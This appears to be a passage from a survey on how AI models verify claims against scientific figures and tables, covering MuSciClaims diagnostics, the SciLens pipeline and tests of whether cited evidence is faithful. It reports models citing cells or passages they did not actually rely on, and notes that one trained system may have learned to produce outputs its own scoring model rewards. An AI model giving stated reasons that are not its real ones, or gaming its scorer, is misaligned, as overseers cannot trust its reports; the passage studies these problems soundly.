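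### Finding the right panel

Checking a claim against a scientific figure often starts with finding the right panel. Lal and colleagues built four diagnostic tasks into MuSciClaims to find the source of models' errors, and ran them on the biology claims. One task, discussed earlier, asks simple questions about what a figure shows. Another asks the model to name the panels that matter for a claim.

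| Model | Panel precision | Panel recall | Panel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 80 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 70 | 61 |
| InternVL3-38B | 46 | 68 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 77 | 50 |

The models usually included the right panel but added irrelevant ones. Some of these additions may be reasonable, because Lal and colleagues extracted the correct panels automatically from the papers, and an author may cite only one panel when another also bears on the claim.

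Having to name the panels first did not help the models reach a verdict. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 56 to 47, while the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL3-38B stayed the same. On a sample of 101 claims, the models' verdicts improved when they were told which panel to use, and improved further when they were shown only that panel. The models still made many mistakes, so finding the panel is only part of the difficulty.

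A third diagnostic removes either the figure or the caption. The scores below are macro-F1 for models that answered at once.

| Model | Figure and caption | Caption only | Figure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-38B | 74 | 64 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 50 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 | 46 | 38 |

GPT-4o did almost as well without the figure as with it, partly because a third of the claims come with an unrelated figure and the caption alone can reveal the mismatch. A fair share of the correct verdicts could therefore be reached without seeing any panel of the figure.

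The last diagnostic compares a model's answers to the original claim and its contradicted version. When the contradicted version altered the description of what the figure shows, GPT-4o changed its answer for only 13 percent of pairs and InternVL3-38B for 67 percent. When it altered the conclusion drawn from the figure, GPT-4o changed its answer for 30 percent and InternVL3-38B for 72 percent. So GPT-4o's main problem on these claims was accepting both versions, whichever panel it named.

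### SciLens: checking a claim part by part

*SciLens*, from June 2026, makes the search for evidence part of reaching the verdict. Suppose the claim is "The Cedar, which dates from 2015, carries more passengers than any other ferry because of its modern design." The system would check it as follows:

1. Split the claim into central parts, which decide the label, and background. The year and the comparison are central. The explanation about modern design is background, which the table need not prove but must not contradict.
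2. Tie each central part to a row, heading, value and unit. The year matches the Cedar's entry of 2015. The comparison needs all three capacities: 310 for the Cedar, 220 for the Alder and 340 for the Birch.
3. Check the qualifiers. Words such as "any", "all" and "highest" are strict, so one exception is enough to refute the claim. Words such as "slightly" and "similar" allow more room.
4. Accept the claim only if the evidence supports every central part. The year is right, but the Birch carries more passengers than the Cedar, so the label is "refuted".

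For a figure, one step lists the relevant panels, axes and categories. The next step matches each name to a colour, marker or label in the image before judging any values. It also checks what the claim or caption says about the colours, which should help with swapped legends.

On the SciClaimEval development set, *SciLens* reports a macro-F1 of 79.2 percent and a pair accuracy of 63.1 percent with Qwen3-VL-30B, compared with 76.0 and 54.8 percent for the same model with a single prompt. Pair accuracy rose from 62.7 to 67.4 percent on tables and from 38.8 to 54.3 percent on figures. It rose from 39.7 to 54.0 percent for swapped legends and from 35 to 70 percent for flipped graphs, though there were only 20 flipped-graph pairs.

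These gains fit the idea that tying names to colours and axes helps, but the paper doesn't test the steps separately. The system also generated more than 23,000 tokens per claim on average and received tables as text where available. Bao and colleagues found that asking models to write out the legend before judging lowered accuracy on the same dataset. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 also do better without such steps.

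SciLens's final check can change a table verdict from "refuted" to "supported" unless an earlier step found an explicit contradiction, so the system can accept a claim without confirming a central part of it. The paper scores only the verdicts and does not compare the cells the system selected with cells marked by people.

### A stated reason may not be the real one

A model may list exactly the right cells without having used them to reach its verdict. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations, calls evidence plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if the model relied on it. If a model remembered that the Cedar is the larger boat, answered "supported", and only then looked up the two capacities, its evidence would be plausible but not faithful.

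Some systems are designed to look for evidence after reaching a verdict. The system in *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), for example, reaches a verdict about an image and then searches for the region that matches its explanation. The paper states that this search does not change the verdict. The small knowledge graphs that serve as explanations in ClimateViz can likewise be accurate without showing how a model reached its label.

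The term "faithfulness" can be misleading. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) trained small models to cite cells for each step of their reasoning about tables, including TabFact's. Their faithfulness score rose from 0.22 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score measures whether another model judges that the cited cells support the written step, which is closer to what DeYoung and colleagues call plausibility. The same scoring model also supplied the reward during training, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that it scores highly.

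Studies of text show that this problem occurs. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. About one citation in seven moved to the altered passage on two of the three Wikipedia-based question sets, and about one in eleven did on the third.

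### Removing the cited cells

The most direct test is to remove the cited evidence and see whether the verdict changes. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its original label when it sees all the evidence x, and r is the part it cites, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a system is 95 percent confident that the Cedar carries more passengers than the Alder, and cites the two capacities. Its confidence falls to 50 percent when those cells are blanked, but only to 93 percent when they are all that is kept, along with their names and headings. The first drop gives a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and the second a sufficiency of 0.02, which is good evidence that the system relied on the cells it cited. If its confidence had stayed at 90 percent with those cells blanked, it would probably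 have based its verdict on something else.

The earlier experiment that deleted relevant rows from infoboxes was a simpler version of this test, and RoBERTa-large usually failed it. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* also requires that deleting an irrelevant row not change the verdict. Without that second check, a model that changes its verdict after any deletion would seem to be using the right cells.

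Khan and Bhuyan show how much such a control can matter. In one version of their test, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage every time, because they had selected passages for which this was true. With the words added, it still cited the passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, a rate that could be mistaken for a huge effect if there were no control.

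Removing evidence can also fail to show that a system used it. If a table gives both a total and the numbers that add up to it, the system can work out a missing number from the rest and keep its verdict. Changing the value is often a better test. If the Cedar's capacity is changed from 310 to 200, a system that relies on that cell should switch to "refuted", while changing the Birch's home port should not affect the verdict.

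Another approach is to give the step that produces the verdict only the selected cells. DeYoung and colleagues regard such designs as faithful by construction, since no other evidence can influence that step. However, the step that selects the cells receives the whole table, so it could reach a verdict first and pass on only the cells that support it. SciLens is not faithful even in this limited sense, because its final step receives the full table or figure again along with the notes from earlier steps. Withholding the full evidence from that step, or changing the cells named in the notes, would show whether its verdicts depend on the evidence it cites.
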